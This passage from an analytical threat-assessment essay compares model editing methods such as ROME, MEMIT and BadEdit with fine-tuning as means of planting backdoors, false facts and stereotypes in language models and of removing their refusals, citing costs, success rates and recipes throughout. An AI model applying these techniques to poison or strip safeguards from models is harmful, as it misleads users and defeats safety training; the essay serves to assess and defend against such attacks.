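A 65-fold difference in cost becomes important when the attacker has to repeat the attack many times. Planting a different backdoor in each of 1,000 copies of GPT-2 XL would cost about $83 by editing and $5,400 by fine-tuning on the full dataset, but only $139 by fine-tuning on fifteen examples.

Fine-tuning is faster, however, when an attacker wants to write many facts into one model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, reports that writing 10,000 facts into GPT-J took 0.48 hours by fine-tuning one layer, 7.4 hours with MEMIT and 12.3 hours with ROME. At $2.50 an hour, that is $1.19, $18.59 and $30.73. ROME is slow because it searches for a new value vector for each fact and applies the edits one after another, at about four seconds each, whereas fine-tuning works on the facts together. MEMIT could run its searches in parallel,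 which would narrow the gap. Fine-tuning was less specific than the edits, so an attacker who used it would gain speed but lose precision.

Fine-tuning is also faster than ROME or MEMIT on newer models. For 1,000 edits to Llama 2 7B, *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) reports about one hour for fine-tuning and about six for ROME or MEMIT. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports 37 hours for 10,000 ROME edits to a LLaMA model. MEND is the exception among editors. Once set up, it can edit 10,000 facts in GPT-J in 98 seconds. For ten facts in LLaMA-7B, Youssef and colleagues cite times of under 7 seconds with MEND and almost 170 seconds with MEMIT.

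The ratio would also matter to an attacker with very little time, such as an intruder with two minutes at a machine that holds the weights, but only if the attacker couldn't obtain the model in advance. If the weights are public, the intruder can fine-tune a copy beforehand and swap the files.

Memory limits which machines can edit or fine-tune a model. The headline gap, 10.4 gigabytes for editing against 60 for fine-tuning, comes mostly from comparing editing three layers with training the whole model. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) used about 8 gigabytes for ROME and about 10 for fine-tuning an MLP layer. On Llama 2 7B, *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* needed somewhat over 40 gigabytes for the editors and about 60 for fine-tuning.

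### What malicious fine-tuning has cost since 2023

For most purposes the absolute price matters most, and fine-tuning's was already low before BadEdit appeared. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers for less than $0.20. They tested the model on 330 new harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The share with the worst rating rose from 1.8% before training to 88.8% after. For the open model Llama-2-7b-Chat, five gradient steps on the same ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50%, and training on fifty examples raised it to 80%.

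OpenAI accepted training data through its fine-tuning service but never released the weights, so nobody outside the company could have used ROME on that model. Attackers can therefore fine-tune some models that they can't edit.

Removing refusals from larger open models cost more at first. In October 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed them from three sizes of Llama 2-Chat and from a Mixtral model on a single GPU, with a budget of under $200 (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*). The 70B model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests. By July 2024, the cost had fallen to under $0.50 for Llama 3 8B (five minutes on an A100) and under $2.50 for the 70B version (45 minutes), according to *Badllama 3*. The 8B model took half an hour on Google's free Colab service. The result can be shared as an add-on file of less than 100 megabytes, which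 anyone can attach to their own copy of Llama without repeating the fine-tuning.

*Badllama 3* credits better algorithms for the fall from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to minutes in 2024. Cheaper hardware helped less. The hourly price of an H100 fell by a factor of 2.4, from $6.62 in late 2023 to about $2.80 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

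Since then the price seems to have levelled off, perhaps because there is so little left to save. *Token Buncher* (2025) tested its proposed defence by attacking models of 3 to 8 billion weights. Each harmful fine-tune took between 1.00 and 1.83 GPU-hours, or $2.50 to $4.58 at the price used above. Some of these runs used reinforcement learning (training by reward), which is more demanding than imitation of examples. At Sarı's A100 price for November 2026, the same runs would cost $1.94 to $3.55. Even extensive trial and error is affordable. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a harmless comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, used 109 GPU-hours for all its pilots, main runs and follow-ups, which cost $88.60 in total.

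Most of these prices are for removing refusals, which may well be easier than planting one falsehood and leaving everything else intact. The nearest equivalent to BadEdit is a backdoor that Qi and colleagues put into GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 200 harmful requests. Half were paired with refusals, and the other half included three "magic words" and were paired with compliant answers. The fine-tuned model gave answers rated most harmful to 4.2% of plain harmful requests and 63.3% of those with the magic words. BadEdit's success rate was much higher, but its task was easier. The result shows that fine-tuning could already hide a backdoor in 2023 with a few hundred examples.

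### Costs that remain

BadEdit's 120 seconds exclude the time needed to estimate C, the matrix used to preserve a layer's usual outputs. Li and colleagues used a copy that other researchers had already computed to edit the same models. For a new model, someone has to compute C, which *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) warned could take "hours-to-days".

Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured this setup time in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*. MEMIT's standard procedure runs 44 million tokens through the model for every layer it will edit. On an A6000 GPU, this took about 1.5 hours per layer for GPT-2 XL. Preparing all the layers that MEMIT edits took 36 hours for GPT-J and 40 for Llama 2 7B. BadEdit changes three layers of GPT-2 XL, so without the ready-made statistics the attacker would have needed about 4.5 more hours. At $2.50 an hour that is $11.25, twice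 the price of the full fine-tune. This is a rough upper figure, because an A6000 is cheaper to rent than an A100. The setup for Llama 2 7B would have cost up to $100, whereas *Badllama 3* stripped the safeguards from a model of similar size for fifty cents.

Gupta and colleagues then showed that nearly all of this work was unnecessary. The formula needs the inverse of C. In GPT-2 XL, C has 6,400 rows, so it can have an inverse once it is built from about 6,400 independent keys. Using that minimum made the edits worse, but twice the minimum gave almost the same results as 44 million tokens for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Llama 2 needed up to ten times the minimum, about 0.25% of the original amount. Setup now takes minutes, although Gupta and colleagues did not test repeated edits to the same model, which BadEdit's batches require. Editing has therefore become cheap for new models too, about a year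 after fine-tuning did.

The largest expense is probably getting people to use the model, and neither way of inserting the backdoor reduces it. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who passes the poisoned model off as a competitive general-purpose one. Users can check that claim, so the attacker may have to deliver a real improvement by ordinary fine-tuning, as the uploader of the news summariser did. If that took as much work as *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, it would cost about seventeen times what BadEdit saved over full fine-tuning. With either method, the attacker would also need a trusted account and would have to test the finished model for side effects.

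### Skill

Skill might be an obstacle even if money isn't. Youssef and colleagues point to ready-made editing libraries and argue that moving the code to more capable models takes only minimal changes. The best direct comparison of editing and fine-tuning slightly favors fine-tuning as the easier route, though it concerns refusal removal. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) packaged both fine-tuning and abliteration, the editing method, for the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Fine-tuning works on any compatible model without further configuration. For abliteration, the user has to write a function that lists every part of the model that writes to the residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer adds to), which requires knowing how the particular architecture fits together.

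Abliteration left the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions almost unchanged, while fine-tuning typically lowered their ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points. But fine-tuning worked on larger models. The toolkit handles models with up to about 300 billion weights on eight H100s. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B with separate code, but could not abliterate it.

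Fine-tuning and editing both take some trial and error. Fine-tuning results depend on settings such as the size of each step, and the toolkit includes an automatic search for good ones. Its harmful training set has only 51 examples, so preparing data takes little work. BadEdit's results also depend on its settings, such as the number of batches the data is split into. On the mother-tongue task, four of the eight triggers that Li and colleagues tried in GPT-2 XL never worked with two batches but worked 86% to 100% of the time with five. An attacker who didn't know this could conclude that the method had failed, although another attempt would cost only eight cents.

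AI agents are making these differences matter less. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calls the engineering skill needed for fine-tuning "a fragile barrier", since an attacker can hand the work to an agent. An agent that can set up a fine-tune can probably also list the layers of an unfamiliar architecture, so it would reduce any advantage either method has in ease of use.

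## Is an edit more precise than a fine-tune?

If fine-tuning cannot change one fact without disturbing many others, an attacker who wants to plant a single inconspicuous falsehood needs an editing method, so editing adds to the threat that fine-tuning already poses. For years, most editing researchers believed that fine-tuning was too imprecise for this. Much of their evidence came from fine-tuning they had set up badly, but they may still be partly right about planting a single fact.

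### Why fine-tuning looked too blunt

A fine-tune could plausibly be less precise than an edit. Suppose someone trains a model on one sentence that places the Space Needle in Paris. Gradient descent can raise the probability of "Paris" after those words by raising it after almost any words. The model can overfit, learning the sentence without learning the fact, and it can forget other things. ROME's matrix C gives some protection against this, but a plain fine-tune has none. *Better Call SAUL* (2024) states the common view that naive fine-tuning gets the target question right but does badly on rewordings and changes the model's predictions on unrelated facts.

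Plain fine-tuning can be much less precise than an edit. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, planted one false fact at a time in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. One edit moved the origins of a man called Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. When prompted about the origins of someone else, Max Mosley, the model should still rank London above Philadelphia. After plain fine-tuning, the models ranked the planted answer above the true one in 92% to 98% of such cases. After edits with ROME, they did so in 16% to 19%, only three to five percentage points more often than the unedited models.

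But Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, improved on plain fine-tuning with two modest changes. They computed the loss only on the answer, not the question, and they added paraphrases and some unedited facts to the training data. Fine-tuning then matched or beat specialised editors on ZsRE and CounterFact, on a score that combines efficacy, generalisation and specificity. The unedited facts penalise changes to things that should stay the same, which is roughly what C does.

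### Training each fact to convergence

Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, traced much of fine-tuning's poor record to the order of training. Editing researchers assumed that corrections would arrive one at a time, so they trained a model on the first fact until it had memorised it, then on the second, and never returned to earlier facts. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set several times and adjusts the weights a little for each fact on each pass. Yang and colleagues switched a common baseline, FT-M, from the first procedure to the second and kept the other settings the same. The table shows the results for 1,000 ZsRE facts. "Capability" is the average score on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, question answering, sentiment, translation and school mathematics.

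| Model | Edit success | Success on rewordings | Capability after editing | Capability before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.3% → 99.7% | 67.2% → 91.8% | 28.3 → 39.3 | 57.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1% → 100% | 24.6% → 83.5% | 18.1 → 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% → 99.8% | 34.6% → 77.6% | 25.4 → 34.3 | 58.5 |

To see what had gone wrong, they split the 1,000 facts into five groups and trained LLaMA-3-8B on one group after another. Afterward, the model got 96% of the last group right but only 51% of the first, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones. With repeated passes, all five groups finished at 97% or higher.

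Another common baseline, FT-L, computes its loss only on the last token of the answer. It never got above 0.6% success with either procedure, so beating it was very little evidence that an editor worked well.

Repeated passes left most of the damage to general capability in place, as the table shows, and made it slightly worse for Mistral. Larger batches reduced the damage more. With a batch size of one, the program changes the weights after every fact, so each step fits the quirks of a single example. Averaging the gradient over several facts first makes the steps steadier. However, larger batches also somewhat lowered the success rate on rewordings.

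The older baselines had also trained whichever layer the locate-then-edit methods used. Yang and colleagues tried other locations, including 160 in LLaMA-3-8B alone. Nearly every location could learn the new facts, so they chose between them based on side effects. Training a whole layer or a whole MLP worked better on rewordings, while training a single MLP matrix did less harm to capability. Early layers were best for rewordings and later ones for preserving capability. They prioritized capability and called the resulting recipe (repeated passes, batches, one chosen location) LocFT-BF.

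They then wrote 3,000 facts from each of three datasets into each of the three models. LocFT-BF had the highest success rate in all nine combinations, beating the runner-up by an average of 34 percentage points, and never lowered a model's capability score by more than 3.4 points. AlphaEdit, which is designed to preserve existing knowledge, reached 64.5% on ZsRE with LLaMA but only about 3% with Mistral and Qwen, where it also cut the capability score to around 15 or 16. LocFT-BF was weak on reworded CounterFact prompts, scoring 12% with Qwen. Putting random text before the training prompts, as MEMIT and AlphaEdit do, raised that to 45%.

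The recipe also worked at a larger scale. Yang and colleagues wrote 100,000 ZsRE facts into Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion weights. The edits succeeded on 99.8% of the original questions and 57.6% of the reworded ones, and the model's capability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5. Two recent editing methods, tested on much smaller models, had worked for 3,000 facts but sharply reduced capability beyond 20,000.

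### One covert edit is a different test

These results show that fine-tuning can write facts without wrecking the model. But the change that helped most with 1,000 corrections does nothing for an attacker planting one falsehood. With only one training example, memorising it before moving on is the same as passing over the whole set repeatedly. Larger batches are also impossible unless the attacker adds other examples.

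Yang and colleagues don't measure specificity either. They measure capability instead, because specificity tests can miss severe damage. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives an example. After an edit that changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL had a perfect specificity score, but its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) had risen from 68 to more than 6,000. Another edit, which changed the location of Vanderbilt University to Toronto, scored zero for specificity but left the model's general abilities intact.

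The reason for the switch is sound, but it risks the opposite error, which is missing real damage. A model that has started saying that every tower in Seattle is in Paris could still pass tests of translation and school mathematics. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, show how much a general benchmark can miss. They edited Llama 3 8B with seven methods and tested it on questions from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions that is one of the five benchmarks Yang and colleagues averaged. Accuracy fell by at most 1.6 percentage points. When they compared the model's answers on unedited subjects before and after the edit, similarity in meaning fell by at least 13.8 points out of 100. Some of that drop is probably harmless rephrasing, but the benchmark would have missed the harmful part as well.

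*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on single edits because it reports specificity. The scores below are for CounterFact, which tests specificity with questions about neighbouring facts. A score of 1 means the edit left those answers unchanged.

| Model | Fine-tuning (FT-M) | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.592 | 0.939 | 0.905 |
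| Mistral-7b | 0.760 | 0.908 | 0.884 |
| Llama-3-8b | 0.138 | 0.845 | 0.828 |

Here ROME is clearly more precise. On ZsRE, where the specificity questions are easier, the gap was mostly smaller, and fine-tuning scored higher than ROME for Mistral (0.937 against 0.839).

The fine-tune in this comparison was still a weak baseline. It trained on one question and answer, with no unedited facts to help keep the rest of the model unchanged. An attacker who followed Gangadhar and Stratos would add paraphrases and some neighbouring facts, which would also make batches and repeated passes relevant again. Comparing that fine-tune with ROME on a single falsehood in a recent model, and testing both on neighbouring facts, would give better evidence about covert attacks than 100,000 benign edits do.

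### Benchmarks that flatter edits

*The Mirage of Model Editing* is better known for finding that edits work far less often than the published success rates of around 96%. When Yang, Sun and colleagues used six methods to correct Llama-2-7b-chat's own mistakes on ordinary questions, only 38.5% of the corrections worked on average.

Most of the gap came from how researchers had scored the answers. They used teacher forcing, in which the scoring program feeds the model the correct answer token by token, so an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions. The program also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model would have added. For Llama-3-8b, letting the model stop on its own reduced ROME's success from 95% to 48% and FT-M's from 100% to 20%. One edited model gave the right date for April Fools' Day but kept going, and its full answer was "April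 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

The 38.5% average understates ROME's performance because it includes two methods that store edits outside the original weights, which scored only 1% and 22%. ROME scored 58.5% and FT-M 61.1%. When the researchers put a short task instruction before each question to Llama-3-8b, ROME and FT-M were again close, at 56% and 53%. Realistic scoring therefore lowers results for both editing and fine-tuning, without generally favoring either. When Yang and colleagues later tested LocFT-BF, they let the models generate freely and trained every method to end its answer with a stop marker, so their near-perfect success rates don't depend on the old shortcuts.

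### Planting a passage

A persuasive falsehood, such as a made-up medical finding with supporting details, may need more than one sentence. Locate-then-edit methods such as ROME take a subject, a relation and a new object as input, which suits short facts better than passages. Researchers have built editors for free text, and in their papers fine-tuning again appeared to work very badly.

Xiong and colleagues again found that the settings caused the poor results. Their best recipe trains one MLP matrix in one layer, computes the loss on every answer token, and puts the examples in the model's chat format. When they computed the loss on only the last token, the combined score for success, rewordings and specificity fell from 85 to 38.

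When Llama 3 8B was asked reworded questions, the recipe's answers scored 97 out of 100 for overlap with the intended text, while the best specialised editor's scored 79. The recipe's average lead over the specialised editors grew from 6.8 to 10.8 points as the number of passages edited together rose from 1 to 100.

This time the researchers measured specificity, using related documents, random documents and short facts. Fine-tuning scored in the same range as UnKE and AnyEdit, the two editors built for passages. It did slightly worse than both on one Llama dataset and slightly better on the other, and it trailed them by about four to five points on Qwen. MEMIT and AlphaEdit disturbed other answers less than fine-tuning did, but that is to be expected because the models they edited hardly learned the passages. On one dataset, AlphaEdit raised the overlap with the intended text only from 24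 to 27.

### How edits go wrong

Editing also has side effects, and the most dramatic is that a single ROME edit can destroy a model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* applied each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of the model and counted a collapse whenever perplexity passed 1,000. Of the 21,919 edits, 77 collapsed GPT-2 XL, 85 collapsed GPT-J and 21 collapsed Llama 2 7B, which is less than 0.4% for each model. The worst GPT-J copy's accuracy fell from 75% to 52% on a test with two options per question, where guessing would score about 50%.

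*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) traced most of these cases to an inconsistency in ROME's code. The denominator of the update formula, (C⁻¹k)ᵀk, uses the same key twice, but the code used the key averaged over random prefixes in one place and the key of the bare subject in the other. The two are usually similar, but when the subject is the first token of the prompt, its bare key is unusual because no tokens come before it. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator then averaged 0.04, compared with 9.6 in normal cases, which made the update enormous. The Llama 2 cases, which involve names ending in a full stop, remain unexplained.

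Using the averaged key in both places fixes the collapse. The highest perplexity among GPT-2 XL's problem cases dropped from about 26,000 to 71, close to the original model's 69. However, the repaired edits took effect only 5% of the time when the question appeared alone, though they always worked when random text came before it. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) presents its own repair but reports that performance still deteriorates after many edits. These problems are at most a nuisance to an attacker planting one falsehood, who can easily spot a collapsed model before uploading it and try a different wording.

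Long series of edits are a more serious problem for locate-then-edit methods. After 1,000 successive edits in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, ROME's success rate was about 0.1% on all three models, and nearly all the unrelated answers had changed too. FT-M still got 23% to 53% of its edits right, but it also changed most of the unrelated answers. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) proposes that long series fail because the edits gradually corrupt the few directions along which a weight matrix acts most strongly, which carry much of the model's general ability. This would limit someone who wanted to rewrite a whole field of knowledge by editing, and LocFT-BF would probably work better for that purpose.

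A covert attacker should worry more about a fault that Ye and colleagues measured after single edits. A model edited to say that Spike Hughes comes from Philadelphia may also favour "Philadelphia" when asked for Hughes's profession. On such questions about the edited subject, models edited with ROME ranked the planted answer above the true one in 51% to 67% of cases, and models edited with MEMIT did so in 70% to 75%. The figure was 2% to 6% for unedited models and 88% to 99.8% for models given plain fine-tuning. These figures compare the probabilities of two answers, so the model would not necessarily say "Philadelphia" when asked.

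ROME's design makes this unsurprising. The key represents the subject, so most questions about Spike Hughes will produce a similar key and retrieve the new value. The edit can meet its objective by teaching the model to say "Philadelphia" whenever Hughes comes up, which is simpler than teaching it where Hughes comes from. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes a related shortcut. In its example, the model tends to give the planted answer even when asked what something is not.

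### Method or target?

Researchers can remove some of this imprecision by changing only the method's settings. Ye and colleagues noticed that MEMIT searches for its target vector in very large steps, which push the vector far outside the range the model normally produces. Taking more, smaller steps reduced the unwanted pull in Llama 3.1 8B, and worked better than MEMIT-LTI, a variant that adds three constraints for the same purpose.

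Fine-tuning varies at least as much. Yang and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LocFT-BF, which trains only a chosen layer, in the same software on 3,000 ZsRE facts. Both methods got at least 95% of the edits right. On Mistral, full fine-tuning cut the capability score from 44.8 to 16.1, while LocFT-BF cut it to 41.4. On LLaMA, full fine-tuning cut the score from 57.3 to 40.4, and LocFT-BF cut it to 56.0. But full fine-tuning on the same facts did not harm Qwen, so the number of weights changed doesn't fully explain the damage.

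Precision seems to depend mainly on how narrowly someone targets an update and on what the procedure protects. ROME has protections built in. It changes only one matrix, uses C to limit changes to how the layer handles its usual inputs, and applies a penalty to keep the subject recognisable. Someone who fine-tunes has to add similar protections by choosing which weights to update and including facts that should stay the same. Even BadEdit, whose side effects were small, wrote in clean examples alongside the poisoned ones. So far, ROME has done better than fine-tuning at leaving neighbouring facts unchanged after a single edit, but the fine-tunes in those comparisons lacked such protections. The results are therefore weak evidence that editing can plant a falsehood more narrowly than a careful attacker could by fine-tuning.

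## Does editing work as well as fine-tuning, and does it last?

Someone who plants a falsehood in a model wants to leave neighbouring facts intact. They also want the model to repeat the falsehood reliably, maintain it when a user asks follow-up questions, and keep repeating it if someone downloads the model and trains it further. In published comparisons, fine-tuning is clearly better than editing at making a model maintain a false claim under follow-up questions. The results are much less clear on reliability and on whether the falsehood survives further training.

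### Short false claims

Chen and colleagues tested editing attacks on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They used jailbreaks to make a language model write false statements, which people and models such as GPT-4 then checked. Some are common false claims, such as that vaccines contain microchips. The others, which they call long-tail misinformation, use specialist terms from medicine, biology, chemistry, physics and geology. One example is the claim that osteoblasts (cells that build bone) impede myelination (the insulation of nerve fibres). They inserted the statements into the models with ROME and by fine-tuning one layer, and also tried putting each statement in the prompt.

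The table shows how often the altered models gave the planted answer to the standard question. For specialist claims, it also shows portability, the score for implications of the claim. Before the attack, the models gave the planted answers at most 5% of the time.

| Model | Common claims, ROME | Common claims, fine-tuning | Specialist claims, ROME | Specialist claims, fine-tuning | Specialist portability, ROME | Specialist portability, fine-tuning |
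|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 90% | 88% | 52% | 67% | 29% | 62% |
| Mistral-v0.1-7b | 85% | 29% | 83% | 42% | 17% | 14% |
| Mistral-v0.2-7b | 73% | 35% | 58% | 16% | 13% | 9% |
| Alpaca-7b | 45% | 78% | 53% | 68% | 6% | 42% |
| Vicuna-7b | 75% | 71% | 80% | 60% | 13% | 31% |

ROME averaged 74% on common claims and fine-tuning 60%, but ROME's lead comes entirely from the two Mistral models. On the other three, fine-tuning averaged 79% and ROME 70%. Fine-tuning's low scores on Mistral are probably due to the training recipe, since Yang and colleagues fine-tuned facts into Mistral-7B with near-perfect success, although they trained in many at once. An attacker without a good recipe for a particular model might still find that ROME works when a quick fine-tune doesn't, though on Alpaca they would find that the fine-tune works and ROME doesn't.

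The portability scores suggest that when ROME plants a specialist claim, the model often doesn't apply it to related questions. After ROME edits, Vicuna gave the planted answer to 80% of standard questions but only 13% of questions about implications. One-layer fine-tuning had higher portability on three of the five models, and much higher on Llama 3 and Alpaca. For common claims, both methods scored about 50%. ROME probably does worse on specialist claims because it attaches the new answer to the key for one name. "Vaccines" and "immunizations" probably have similar keys because both appear often in the training data, but the links between two names for an obscure cell may be weaker.

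The prompt worked best of the three on every model except Llama 3, with success rates of 94% to 99% for common claims, but it leaves the weights unchanged.

### Stereotypes, and what one of them does to other answers

Chen and colleagues also planted biased sentences, such as "Poor performer in math is female". They then described a girl and a boy joining a maths class and asked the model for the poor performer's gender. The scores move in steps of 4 points for gender and 3.7 for race, which suggests they used only about 25 sentences for gender and 27 for race.

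After ROME edits, the models gave the stereotyped answer 88% to 96% of the time for gender and 82% to 100% for race. Fine-tuning matched or beat ROME on Llama 3, Alpaca and Vicuna, but again did worse on both Mistral models, scoring only 28% for gender on the newer one. Its effect sometimes carried over to reworded questions far better than ROME's did. For gender sentences in Vicuna, fine-tuning scored 96% on these questions and ROME scored 24%. The attack added little to some of these high scores, because unedited Alpaca already gave the stereotyped answer in 76% of the gender tests.

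A single planted stereotype also affected answers on other subjects. Chen and colleagues planted five randomly chosen sentences for each kind of bias in Llama 3, one at a time, and averaged the results. They tested the model with questions that don't contain enough information to answer. In one, a woman and a man were late for a board meeting, and the model is asked for the gender of the secretary. Both ROME and one-layer fine-tuning raised bias scores in several categories, including ones unrelated to the planted sentence, while the prompt had much less effect. Editing is therefore not the only way to make a model more biased with one sentence.

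The measure may exaggerate the corruption. It counts "unknown" as the unbiased answer and any definite answer as biased, whether or not the answer fits a stereotype. The attack trains the model to name a gender or race when the correct answer is "unknown". Some of the increase in measured bias could therefore come from the model guessing more often rather than becoming more biased against any group.

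Neither attack changed general benchmark scores much. When Chen and colleagues planted misinformation in Llama 3, its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 62.4% to 61.1% with ROME and to 62.0% with fine-tuning. Scores on three other benchmarks changed by less than one point with either method. One is a school mathematics test on which the unedited model reportedly scored 99.6%. That looks too high for a model of this size, so the mathematics result probably means little. The other results give no sign that a narrow edit damages general ability less than a narrow fine-tune does.

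### Does the model act as if the claim were true?

A model can say that vaccines contain microchips when asked directly, yet reason about everything else as if they didn't. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured "belief depth", their term for how far a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. The term describes the model's behavior and internal states, and doesn't require the model to have beliefs in the human sense.

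They planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The facts ranged from plausible to absurd:

- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries;
- false but conceivable events before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022;
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane from the air;
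- blatant errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

Each fact came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with supporting evidence and consequences. Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of planting this material. The first was a persuasive system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before a conversation), the best of twenty. The second was AlphaEdit. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true, and the target model trains on them.

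To test whether a planted fact generalises, the researchers gave the model tasks where the fact mattered only indirectly. One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For this fact, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last at their working temperature. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous cases.

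To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In other tests, they asked it to find the error in a passage that assumed the planted fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

AlphaEdit did badly on both kinds of test. It often planted one aspect or consequence of a fact without making the model's other answers consistent with it. With the system prompt, the model used the false fact in its work but often abandoned it when challenged. After synthetic document fine-tuning, the model mostly used the planted facts in related tasks and defended them in debate. It sometimes tried to persuade its opponent by citing details from the invented documents.

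More reasoning time didn't consistently weaken the planted claims either. Slocum and colleagues used the same method on Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length, and tried four ways of making it reason for longer. They averaged the results over six facts. In one case, the model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still gave 450°F as the answer.

Blatant falsehoods were the main exception. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. For the third kind of test, Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that use the model's internal states to separate true statements from false ones. The probes mostly classified the fine-tuned falsehoods as true, except for the most blatant ones. A stricter version, run on a smaller model, could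 tell most planted falsehoods from genuine facts but missed the most plausible ones. An attacker would therefore have more success with a false detail about a recent event than with a claim that contradicts basic science.

AlphaEdit was poorly suited to this task, as Xiong and colleagues' results with passages had already suggested. Slocum and colleagues had to break each multi-paragraph story into single-sentence facts and insert them separately. They tried several variations of each method and reported the best, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap. But their result is weak evidence about an attacker who needs only a one-word answer to one question. It matters for someone who wants a made-up medical finding to shape a model's advice over a whole conversation, which fine-tuning can achieve and AlphaEdit could not.

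### The price of depth

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They added the web pages, and a tag at the start of each synthetic document, because otherwise the model brought up the planted fact in answers to unrelated questions. Careful fine-tunes in other editing studies also needed extra data to keep their effects narrow.

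The cost depends on how long the documents are. If they averaged 500 tokens, the set would contain 40 million tokens, close to the 44 million that MEMIT's standard setup processes for each layer it edits. Training on text takes roughly three times as much computation as processing it, and a language model would first have to write half of the set. At the prices used earlier, the total would probably be tens or hundreds of dollars for a 70B model. That is far more than the eight cents for a BadEdit backdoor in GPT-2 XL, but still not much for a determined attacker.

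A cheaper fine-tune might not work as well. Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained on paraphrases of the invented story generalised less than one trained on varied documents, and they concluded that variety was a key reason their method worked. We shouldn't assume that a malicious fine-tune on a few hundred rewordings, the kind that makes fine-tuning look almost free, implants a falsehood as deeply as a much larger fine-tune does. Editing saves more money here than it does for simple backdoors, but the falsehood it implants is shallower than one from a large fine-tune.

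### BadEdit on newer models

BadEdit is the usual evidence that editing is a powerful way to plant backdoors. In its original tests, it worked on nearly every triggered input. In 2026, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reported a retest on two newer Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion weights, and a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. All three were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or refuse requests. The retest used the original paper's data for two of its tasks, marking film reviews as negative and filing news stories under sport.

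| Model | Attack success, film reviews | Accuracy without trigger, film reviews | Attack success, news | Accuracy without trigger, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 20.7% | 61.7% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3B | 1.7% | 49.9% | 40.0% | 32.3% |
| Qwen 4B | 10.9% | 81.9% | 0% | 51.5% |

Several of these models could barely do the tasks. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy on the film reviews, which have two possible labels, and 25% on the news stories, which have four. The 3-billion-weight Llama did no better than guessing on the reviews. Its 40% success rate on the news stories is also hard to interpret, because the researchers counted only stories that weren't already about sport and that the model classified correctly without the trigger. With accuracy this low, the figure may be based on very few stories.

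Weak models can't fully explain the poor retest results, though. In the original experiments, GPT-2 XL was little better than guessing at clean reviews, yet its backdoor still worked. In the retest, Qwen got 82% of reviews right, but the backdoor worked on only 11% of them. The Qwen result is the retest's best evidence that something went wrong with the attack itself.

The researchers suggest that current models are deeper, so the effect of changing two layers fades before it reaches the output. This is doubtful because GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, more than any of the three newer models, and the 1-billion-weight Llama is smaller than GPT-2 XL in every respect relevant to the explanation. BadEdit had also worked on Llama 2. A fault in the retest's settings seems at least as likely. The retest edited two layers of each model, whereas the original edited three, and BadEdit is sensitive to how the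 attacker divides the data into batches.

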